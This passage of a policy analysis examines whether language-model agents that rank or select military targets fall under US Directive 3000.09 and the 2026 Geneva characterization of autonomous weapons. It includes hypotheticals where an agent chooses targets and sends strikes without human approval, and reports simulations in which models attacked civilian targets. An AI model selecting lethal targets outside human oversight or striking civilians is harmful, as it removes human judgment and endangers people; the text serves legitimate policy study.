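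Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, identify a gap in this duty. The department need not report again if it extends a waiver beyond the estimated period, and an open-ended waiver could last for years without another notice. For headquarters software, a larger gap is that Section 1061 covers only waivers, and only a weapon that needs the review can have one. If officials decide that a program is not a weapon system, or that a weapon is exempt, they have no waiver to report.

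Other laws fill part of this gap. The department must notify the same committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Through 2029, it must also send them an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Section 1061 added legal reviews to its contents, but the report would still omit a targeting program that nobody classed as a weapon.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

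According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons and has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. Many news reports have wrongly said that the policy bans these weapons or requires people to control them directly.

The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment can cover how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not have to include a separate decision about each target. Suppose a commander has good evidence that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, and sends an autonomous weapon to search that area for two hours and attack any warship it finds. Nobody approves the particular ship, but the commander has used judgment in choosing the area and time limit and in assessing the evidence that no one else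 was there. Such a weapon would need the senior review, but the directive does not forbid it.

The department left "appropriate" open on purpose. In an August 2018 paper, the US government called it "a flexible term" and argued that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. A practical argument for this flexibility is that a gun like the Phalanx would be of little use against a salvo of missiles if an officer had to approve every shot. The government has also argued that automated identification and selection can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

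Because the standard is flexible, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weapon meets it. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. The requirement also concerns what a weapon's design and procedures *allow* people to do. A screen that gives an officer enough information to judge a target may therefore meet the requirement even if the officer has forty requests waiting and approves each one without reading it. Separate duties to use weapons with "appropriate care" and to train operators address such behavior, but they are just as general.

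Under the directive, an offensive, fully autonomous weapon needs approval, and the public does not know whether any has received it. When reporters asked in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorize any such weapon, which is a stronger conclusion than the text supports.

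During the Iran campaign, Defense One reported a policy that required people to select all targets. Directive 3000.09 contains no such general rule. If such a rule bound commanders, it came from another source, such as the campaign's rules of engagement, and officials could change it without revising the directive.

### Can headquarters software be a weapon system?

The department does not define "weapon system" in the directive and refers readers to its dictionary of military terms. Past editions of that dictionary describe a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. A program that summarizes reports is clearly not a weapon, and most weapons can work without it. The computer that aims a missile battery is clearly part of a weapon system, even though it also runs software. Command software falls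 between these two cases, and whether it is part of a weapon system depends on whether the weapons could find and attack targets without it.

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems," an exclusion absent from the 2012 text. Its addition suggests that the department wanted to keep support software outside the directive. But the exclusion is circular, since it gives no way to recognize a weapon system. Under the directive, the parts of a weapon system may also be far apart. One exemption, for example, covers networked defenses in which the weapon is not at the base it protects.

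There are good reasons for the usual reading that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. By definition they apply no force, and treating every database and planning tool as a weapon would subject much ordinary office software to weapons testing. Oddly, though, the directive's testing rules apply to a ranking algorithm that runs in a drone's control station, but probably not to the same algorithm if it runs in a headquarters and its list reaches the drone's operator by message.

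#### What "activated" means for software that never stops

The directive does not define "activated". The word is clear enough for a missile, since somebody launches it or switches on its seeker at a particular moment. But headquarters software runs all day, and an agent inside it may begin a task because a new report has arrived.

If activation means starting the software, the agent may have been activated months ago, and everything it has done since counts as action "once activated". If activation means giving the agent a task, the officer who wrote the instruction activated it, and it then matters whether that instruction selected any targets. If only the weapon can be activated, all of the agent's work comes before activation.

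The last reading does not settle the case in which an agent chooses a building and sends its coordinates to a missile, which flies there. The missile by itself is not autonomous, because it did not select the target. It was not used as a semi-autonomous weapon either, because no operator selected the target. But together, the agent and the missile selected and attacked a target without a person. Whether the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon applies therefore depends on whether officials treat them as one system or two.

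#### Who is the operator?

In most headquarters, the commander who approves a target does not operate the weapon that attacks it, and the directive distinguishes "commanders and operators". The sensible reading therefore accepts a commander's selection that the pilot or gun crew carries out. A strict reading would require the pilot or gun crew to select the target, which is not how targeting works.

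Suppose a weapon has no crew, and the command software launches a munition directly when an officer presses "approve". The officer must be the operator, since there is nobody else. But then the screen is the weapon's control panel, and it is hard to argue that the software behind it is not part of the weapon system.

Four versions of the fictional headquarters show where the 2023 definitions lead:

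| What happens | Who selects the target? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends the launcher, the commander approves it, and a pilot attacks | The commander | The agent is decision support, outside the directive |
| The commander approves the launcher, and the software sends a homing munition | The commander | The munition is semi-autonomous; the software may be part of the same weapon system |
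| The commander approves attacks on "any launcher in this valley today", and the agent finds launchers and sends munitions | The agent, because a type of target is not a specific target group | Autonomous, if the agent and munitions count as one weapon system |
| The agent chooses a target and sends a missile without asking anyone | The agent | Autonomous, if the agent and missile count as one weapon system |

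In the third version, the commander has approved a type of target in advance, and a log would show a human decision before every strike, but the agent would still select each launcher. NATO's standing instructions for urgent targets, like the commander's order, name a type of target in advance, but under those instructions people identify the particular vehicle.

The department has not published an answer for such cases. Just Security says it is unclear how the policy would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and warns that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. A directive that classifies weapons one at a time might not classify any part of such a network as autonomous.

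Under the directive, changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests must be tested to confirm that they have not weakened its safety features. If the directive applied to software, staff who build their own functions on language models, as Maven Logic allows, could no longer adjust how a program ranks targets from one day's list to the next without some form of test.

### Rules that apply outside the directive

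Even when targeting software is not a weapon, the law of war and the rules of engagement bind the people who order and carry out a strike it recommends. An officer who accepts its ranked list of targets must still have a lawful target and positive identification. These rules govern the attack, but they do not require anyone to test the software or keep a record of the targets it discarded.

The directive requires lawyers to review each weapon the services plan to acquire or modify, before anyone uses it, to check that it is consistent with domestic and international law. But this requirement also applies to weapon systems, so a separate targeting program can fall outside it for the same reason that it falls outside the senior review.

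The department's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in February 2020, apply more broadly, to all of its AI capabilities, which would include a language model that ranks targets. They require staff to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and relevant personnel to understand how a system works and be able to audit its methods and data sources. The department must also test each system for its defined uses and be able to switch it off. However, Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials told the office that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its guidelines.

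Congress ordered a more systematic check in Section 1533 of the same 2026 defense act, which requires the department to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year. Maven, with more than 100,000, should easily qualify. An agent that a 20-person targeting cell built for itself might not, unless assessors treated it as part of Maven. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful and consequential systems might have very few users. They also contrast the law's attention to security with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

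### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI is adopted deliberately and that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

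That instruction leaves the content of the revision almost entirely open. The memorandum does not tell the department to require human approval of each target or to drop the standard of appropriate human judgment, and it does not mention decision-support systems. Its general policy calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Either expanding the directive to cover agents and command software or shortening the senior review would be consistent with the memorandum.

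The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, and ordered replacements. Officials were to issue a policy for AI in national security systems by September 3 and submit standard testing methods for White House review by October 3. These could affect targeting software more than a new weapons directive would, because they apply to AI in general. The public may not see all of them, since a classified annex was also due and the testing methods may have classified parts.

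Three months after the deadline, no new directive is public, but the department has continued to reorganize around autonomous weapons. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to have a new four-star command for drones and robots working by October 2027. Her article quotes the command's approved mission and lists its deadlines but does not mention a revised directive. The department may have missed the date, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it. If it has finished one, the defense committees should already know, because the department must report changes to them within 30 days. The law does not require it to tell anyone else, although Congress's drafts of the next defense act would rewrite parts of the policy in public.

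## What do international definitions include and leave out?

The closest thing to an agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon is a paragraph that government experts adopted in Geneva on September 4, 2026. It treats weapons and software that operate together as one system, so it could cover both a drone and the language model in a headquarters that sends it out. It leaves out systems when people have determined the specific targets. The paragraph is not binding, and governments already interpret parts of it differently.

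The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular kinds of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as delegations commented. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reported that 128 countries agreed to the resulting text.

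### What the experts agreed

Paragraph 25 of their report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls this description a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves key questions open.

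The experts call this a characterization, and In den Bosch stressed that it was only a working one. Hours before its adoption, he read out the understandings behind it. According to an automated United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. The characterization therefore depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. Some delegations had proposed tests based on a system's purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt them.

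American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. The Geneva text's characterization does not depend on intended use, but a system can still fall outside it because of what people do before a particular attack.

Delegates spent much of the final week debating the word "lethal." Greece and South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force. Belgium worried that this would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Panama pointed out that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. In the compromise, the main sentence mentions loss of life, while subparagraph (b) covers any use of a system that has the described capability. An autonomous drone that could kill a driver therefore still meets the definition when it destroys an empty truck.

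### Identify, select and engage

Diplomats call identifying, selecting and engaging a target the "critical functions", and they argued for years about how a definition should join them. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions of the opening section of the chair's text, issued on two successive days in September 2025, and a paper on the critical functions, issued the next day.

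The choice between "and" and "or" in a definition can determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous. For example, a drone might circle above a road and label every vehicle it detects. An officer then taps one truck on a screen, and the drone attacks it. A definition that covers machines able to identify *or* select a target, and then engage it, would include this drone. A definition that requires the machine to identify, select *and* engage the target would exclude it, because the officer selected the truck.

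The chair's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used "and", which is the narrower option. The June 2026 draft and the adopted paragraph also used "and".

How narrow the definition is depends on what each verb covers. In most accounts of autonomous weapons, an operator describes a type of target in advance and the machine finds an example of it. Sari notes that "selection" could mean both steps or only the second. If it means both, no machine does all the selecting, and a literal reader could conclude that nothing meets the definition. If it means only the second, the machine does select, but the definition leaves out the operator's part in choosing the target. Sari suggests that definitions should rely less on the words joining the functions and more on how the operator and the system divide the work.

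That advice suits headquarters software. When an agent checks drone video and an officer accepts its conclusion, both have helped identify the target, and the choice between "and" and "or" doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When people have determined the target

Subparagraph 25(a) of the report, which began as paragraph 1A of the June 2026 draft, excludes a system from the characterization when military personnel determine its specific target or "specific group of targets". They may be the people who plan the attack, those who decide on it or those who carry it out. If they define only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, the exclusion does not apply.

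This exclusion is wider in one respect than the American one, which depends on selection by an operator. The personnel named in the Geneva text clearly include a commander who decides on an attack but never touches the weapon.

#### One target or a group

Delegations disagreed over the wording "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "a group of specific targets", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also proposed. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for August 31, Bangladesh reasoned that a "specific group of targets" might let a machine pick out individuals within a broader category, whereas a "group of specific targets" makes clear that a person determined each member. South Korea thought the change redundant.

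Norway gave examples the next day of what it understood the exclusion to cover, according to the United Nations transcript. They were a single vehicle with a known license plate and a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. The tanks form a group because they are in the same place at the same time, even if nobody has singled out each one. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not form such a group, even if the operator had determined each one individually.

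In den Bosch kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and explained in his closing statement that it means a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A category does not qualify if the system decides which objects within it to attack. This definition is close to the American idea of a specific target group, but it omits Norway's condition that the targets be together.

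The omission matters for the fictional headquarters' ten approved targets. They are probably scattered across the country, but the commander approved each one. They could be a specific group under the chair's explanation, and a system that chose which six to strike could then remain outside the characterization. Under Norway's reading, they would not be a group.

#### Time and place

A person's decision about a target can also become outdated. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon searches and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed adding the moment and circumstances of the attack, and In den Bosch then circulated a version that would also require personnel to determine "the moment of engagement".

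Suppose an officer orders a drone to sink a particular ship but lets the drone choose when to attack. Under the version with the added condition, the drone would count as autonomous because the officer determined the target but not the time. Without that condition, the exclusion would apply.

Israel opposed the condition, arguing that what matters is who determines the target. China said that some weapons since the First World War activate passively, so their operators cannot know the exact moment in advance, and that requiring them to know it would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Japan considered the moment hard to determine precisely and preferred the American proposal, "timing of attack".

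Britain proposed the wording "circumstances of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can determine in advance how the weather or an enemy will behave, and suggested that personnel should instead take into account the "anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea supported Singapore's wording, which seems the most practical of the proposals because personnel would have to consider what might change but not predict it.

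The understanding that In den Bosch read out on the last evening rests on who determined the targets and mentions neither time nor place.

| What people determine before the attack | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| One vehicle, by its license plate | Yes |
| A convoy on a particular road, but not each tank in it | Yes; probably not if the text had said "group of specific targets" |
| Three individual fighters in different places | Probably on the chair's explanation; not on Norway's reading |
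| Any missile launcher in a valley | No, because the system determines which launchers to attack |
| One ship, with the drone choosing the hour | Yes on the chair's explanation; not if personnel also had to determine the moment |

### Could a language model in a headquarters be a component?

The drafts described the connection between weapons and other technology differently. A November 2024 draft used the phrase "integrated combination", and the December 2025 version used "functionally integrated combination". In June 2026 the phrase was "functionally integrated technological components". The adopted text refers only to components "operating together".

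In his article for EJIL: Talk!, Sari reads functional integration strictly, so that a component belongs to the weapon system only if the weapon needs it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" suggests a looser connection. In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, and different programs may check it or pass it on. The combination that counts as a weapon system can then change during an operation, and it may be impossible to list its parts in advance.

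In den Bosch told delegations that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one, "functionally integrated". Israel and South Africa both welcomed the change, but for different reasons, and each could read the new text as supporting its own position. Israel had found the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad. South Africa welcomed the new one because it covered functions that a weapon performs together with "a broader set of systems and capabilities".

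In one version of the fictional headquarters, the agent identifies the launcher, chooses to attack it and sends the coordinates to an armed drone. The command software forwards the order without waiting for a person to approve it.

On the narrow reading, the language model is not a component of the weapon, because the drone can fly to coordinates from any person or program, and the model also summarizes reports and drafts orders. The drone itself did not select the launcher, so the attack would fall outside the characterization, just as it could fall outside the American directive.

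On the broad reading, the model and the drone operate together. The model identifies and selects the target and the drone engages it, so the combination has every capability that paragraph 25 describes. This reading fits the adopted words better, because the main sentence requires the combination to have the three capabilities but does not require any single machine to have all of them. The comparison with a weather station is also weak, since a weather station does not choose the target.

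However, the broad reading could include too much. Sari warns that a literal reading of "capable" could bring in parts of a network simply because they might contribute to an attack. If every link that might help find a target counted as part of an autonomous weapon, the term would cover much of a network like Ukraine's Delta. It would be sensible to count only components that perform one of the three functions, but the main sentence does not contain that limit.

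Adding an approval button only partly changes the result. If the commander determines that the drone should attack this particular launcher, the exclusion applies to the attack. But if staff can switch off the approval step in the settings, the model and drone can still attack without it. The same combination could therefore be outside the characterization for one strike and inside it for the next. In den Bosch's explanation also leaves open whether a commander who accepts a machine's proposal has "determined" the target or only agreed to it.

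### The Red Cross, Britain, NATO and the United States

The ICRC, which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, uses a shorter definition. In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, it describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". The definition does not mention identification or death. It would exclude the drone whose operator taps a truck, because the operator selects the truck.

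The ICRC takes a stricter view of what autonomy permits. It holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, and it suggests that operators must finish verifying a target before they activate the weapon. It also wants a treaty, and it published a working paper on the treaty's critical elements three days before the experts' last session (ICRC, 2026).

Britain took a more technical position in Geneva, arguing for keeping the word "can" before "identify, select, and engage". Several delegations supported this because it made clear that the test was capability. Britain also proposed considering the circumstances of an engagement, which would have narrowed the exclusion. When it welcomed the report in September, Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to work on these weapons and looked forward to a new mandate with broad support, but it did not ask for a treaty.

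NATO is not a party to the convention, and its members did not take a common position. Greece wanted to mention lethal force, while Belgium, Denmark and Norway had reservations. Türkiye opposes a binding treaty, while Norway was helping to lead efforts to start negotiations, according to a Geneva group quoted by The Express Tribune. NATO's definition of targeting describes the work of a headquarters and does not specify which machines are autonomous.

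The United States set out part of its view in a September 2025 working paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. According to Sari, the paper analyzes these systems as weapons that apply force. That approach easily excludes software that only gives advice, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to include software that sends its own choice of target to a missile.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

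Definitions determine which systems a rule covers, but governments also disagree about what the rule should require of people. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, argues that rules preserving this control must cover a wide range of weapon systems. It has also asked states to drop "lethal" from the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

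The phrase has no agreed meaning, but some states have said what they think it should require. Bangladesh told the August session that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to the specific targets. By that standard, a commander who authorized attacks on any launcher in a valley would not have exercised enough control, even if they had studied the valley carefully.

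A 2025 background paper from the chair used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), who wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for a women's peace organization that campaigns for a treaty. Many delegations considered the American phrase too weak.

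An officer can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and have no influence on it afterward, while "control" suggests that someone can still direct or stop it. The American reference to judgment therefore fits weapons that search on their own for hours, and the campaigners' call for control makes such weapons harder to justify.

Both In den Bosch and Türkiye described the adopted elements as referring to control and human judgment, without the word "meaningful". The programme of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event during the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

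Governments interpret even the remaining words differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. Russia told the September preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. If every state can choose its own method, two armies could accept the same phrase even though one reviews each target and the other only switches the system on.

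### Does decision-support software need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Targeting software could come under this duty as part of a weapon system, or as a means or method of warfare by itself.

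The first route depends on paragraph 25. If a headquarters language model and a drone form one autonomous weapon system, lawyers would have reason to review both. Sari writes in EJIL: Talk! that states might also have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, treating it as part of a weapon system merely because it could feed information into a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. He says it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

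The second route does not require any connection to a weapon. "Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a program that chooses which buildings a commander considers can affect an attack more than the missile's guidance does. Sari, however, holds that the rules on weapons govern systems that apply force, and he does not count decision-support systems among them. A very broad duty would also cover map software and radios, with little benefit to civilians.

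A workable review would have to examine a particular use. A missile has a range, a seeker and an accuracy that testers can measure, but a language model's performance depends on its task, its instructions and the databases it can search. The same model may summarize reports well but rank targets badly. A legal opinion on the model in general would be of little use in assessing the agent that a targeting cell built with it last week. Maven's move from Claude to newer models also shows why the word "new" is hard to apply, because an army can replace the model that interprets the evidence while keeping the same screen and weapons.

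Counting a model as a component has consequences beyond legal review. In den Bosch said the adopted elements include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement could be harder to meet than legal review for a language model whose ranking may change when somebody rewords a request.

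States have different duties to review weapons. Türkiye is not a party to the protocol and said that each state would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 of the report according to its own obligations. The United States is also not a party, but it requires weapons reviews under its own directive.

### What the November conference decided

On September 3, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed a former paragraph 34 from his draft of the experts' report because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things, and later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report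 did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The report recommended that the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16, endorse the elements without prejudice to later discussions and decide by consensus how work would continue. A clear majority of governments wanted to go further and supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a deadline of one year.

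The fullest account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The majority first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft on screen at about 2 a.m. on November 21, the conference would "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open.

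Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia and concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Russia said in September that the convention was the best place to address the subject and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

Løvold reports no change to the characterization, so paragraph 25 remains the latest version that the convention's members have agreed on. Its terms leave future understandings open, so the drafters of the new instrument may keep it, change it or start again. Any version will need the consent of both Russia and the United States.

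## When does ranking targets amount to selecting them?

Ranking amounts to selection when the order of the list determines which targets people leave aside. This can happen because the software shows an officer only the top of the list, or because there are too few weapons to strike every target on it. A program that ranks forty targets and shows all forty therefore selects less than one that shows only the top five, even if both use the same scores.

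Ranking targets, which armed forces call prioritization, is routine staff work. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Such a system's share of the selection depends on which of four outputs it produces.

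### From a full list to an order

A full ranked list shows every candidate the program considered, so an officer can still scroll down to the fortieth target. But the list omits objects the program never treated as candidates. An analyst who checks only the objects that software has labeled will not find a launcher it failed to label.

A shortened list leaves out targets below a certain rank or score, and the officer cannot see them unless the screen has a way to bring them up.

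When a system recommends a single target, the officer can only approve or reject it. Sari observes that this kind of automation may narrow an operator's decision "to one of confirmation".

An assignment pairs a target with a weapon and goes straight to that weapon, so nobody has any options to consider. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes such a procedure for interceptors. A conventional algorithm makes the first pairs. In each later round, a language model receives the positions and speeds of the interceptors and targets, along with the previous pairs, and returns new ones. Other software checks the reply and steers each interceptor toward its target until the next round. The published loop has no step at which a person approves the pairs.

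### Three candidates for one place

On the morning before the launcher appears, the fictional headquarters has chosen nine of the day's ten targets. Three candidates remain for the last place. A is a very important command bunker, but it will still be there next week. B is an ammunition depot that trucks have begun to empty. C is a mobile radar that will probably move tonight.

The agent scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for importance and for urgency, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. With weights of 0.7 for importance and 0.3 for urgency, the bunker gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

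| Candidate | Importance | Urgency | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, command bunker | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.72** | 0.60 |
| B, ammunition depot | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| C, mobile radar | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | **0.70** |

The bunker ranks first with the first pair of weights and the radar ranks first with the second, although the targets are the same. Their order switches when the weight on importance crosses 0.6. If the agent shows only the top two targets, an officer using the first pair of weights never sees the radar, which scores 0.01 below second place.

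The depot is the only candidate that scores at least 0.6 on both measures, but no pair of weights ranks it first. A commander who wanted a target with no low score would need a different formula, such as one that ranks each candidate by the lower of its two scores. Whoever decided to add up weighted scores therefore ruled out the depot before anyone set a weight.

The ranking is supposed to follow the commander's intent, so ideally the commander would set the weights or approve them in writing. The commander would then in effect have chosen the bunker over the radar in advance, perhaps without knowing about either target, and could change the rule if the result looked wrong. But the weights might also be a contractor's default settings, or an analyst might have adjusted them last week. Whoever set them would then have the most influence over the choice, and might not know that a choice had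 been made.

The scores matter as much as the weights. If an analyst had rated the radar's importance at 0.65 instead of 0.5, the radar would have ranked first even with the original weights.

### Ranking from written guidance

A language model can rank targets without any stated weights. The commander's guidance might read, "Concentrate on the enemy's ability to command its forces, but do not miss fleeting opportunities." The model then ranks the bunker first, the radar second and the depot third, and gives a sensible reason for each.

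An analyst could work out that this order fits a weight for importance between 0.60 and 0.67. But the model may not have used weights, and it may treat the next three candidates differently. Its written reasons may not describe how it arrived at the order. A reviewer can repeat a formula's calculation and find the number that decided the result, but can only ask the model again and see whether the answer changes.

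Rewording the guidance may well change the ranking. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) includes pairs of answers from experiments on models' sensitivity to prompt wording. The inconsistency scores for the printed examples, all from OpenAI models, range from 0.15 to 0.83. These models are old, and their task was to give advice in a crisis. Still, an agent with the same weakness could swap the bunker and the radar because a staff officer had rephrased the guidance.

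The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles. It wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", as quoted in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026). Davidovic argues that language-model agents take over interpreting such instructions. The agents divide a goal into smaller goals and rank them, and their stored record of earlier events can change the ranking.

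Her minimum standard is that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for an outcome. The weighted formula can meet it, because the bunker ranked first when the commander gave importance more than twice the weight of urgency. The written guidance fits the standard less well, because part of the explanation is how the model interpreted "fleeting", which no person decided.

Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake. This example doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the commander could read all three files and overrule the model. Staff could also have the model suggest weights for a person to approve, then calculate the ranking with ordinary arithmetic. Human staff interpret written guidance too, although a commander can question the officer who interpreted it.

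### A choice or a piece of advice?

Sari begins with the everyday meaning of selection, which is choosing between alternatives. It requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers some over others. In this narrow sense, selection includes choosing among targets but not finding out what they are.

Sari finds the same meaning in the law. The International Criminal Court, for example, has described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". The filters he describes in the targeting cycle include such choices, and one of them sets the order of attack. On this view, ranking targets is part of selecting them, whether a person or a machine does it.

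A ranking program that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, because it applies no force. Sari favors a broader meaning of "select" that includes identification. Successive Geneva drafts alternated between including and excluding it.

The usual reply is that a ranking is only advice as long as a person can choose otherwise and sometimes does. While directing the geospatial agency that ran Maven, Frank Whitworth called the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze quotes him in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* but warns that having a human present does not guarantee human judgment. She argues that analysts and operators need time and space to think about what a system's output will lead to.

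To be able to depart from the ranking, an officer needs to see the alternatives and have time to compare them. Officers' actual choices are harder to interpret, because one who accepts fifty recommendations in a row may be deferring to the machine or may have checked all fifty and found them good.

| Output | Has the software set targets aside? | Can the officer choose otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranked list | Only those it never listed | Yes, given time to read the list |
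| Shortened list | Yes, everything below the cut-off | Yes, but only among the targets shown |
| Single recommendation | Yes, all but one | The officer can refuse but has nothing to compare |
| Assignment sent to a weapon | Yes, and the choice takes effect | No, unless someone can stop the weapon in time |

The two arguments lead to largely the same conclusions about the first and last rows, that a full list leaves the decision open and an assignment makes it. The exception is a full list with more targets than the available weapons can strike, such as the fictional headquarters' ten approved targets for six strikes. In that case, the commander makes the selection only by checking which targets rank below sixth.

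The disagreement is over shortened lists and single recommendations, where the software and the officer each do part of the selecting. When the agent recommends the bunker and the officer approves it, the officer decides that forces should attack the bunker, but the agent has already excluded the radar from the officer's consideration. American policy on semi-autonomous weapons requires only that an operator select the target, and the officer's approval probably meets that requirement.

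The law of war can also require the comparison. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If the bunker is under an apartment block and the radar is in an empty field, an officer who sees only the bunker cannot make that choice, however thoroughly the staff check the bunker. When the software recommends a single target, the claim that it only advises is therefore weak unless the officer can also see the alternatives.

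Sari discusses a related objection to the definitions. If selection meant only final approval, a person who rubber-stamped a machine's proposals would be enough to keep the system from counting as an autonomous weapon. He accepts this concern as valid and thinks a definition based on the division of work would address it.

### What models chose in simulated wars

A headquarters' choice of language model matters more if models rank and choose targets differently. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station or a port,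 and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten each set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. On average, LLaMA-3.1 made 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. Six countries could take 252 actions in a simulation, so these strikes were a small share of the possible actions.

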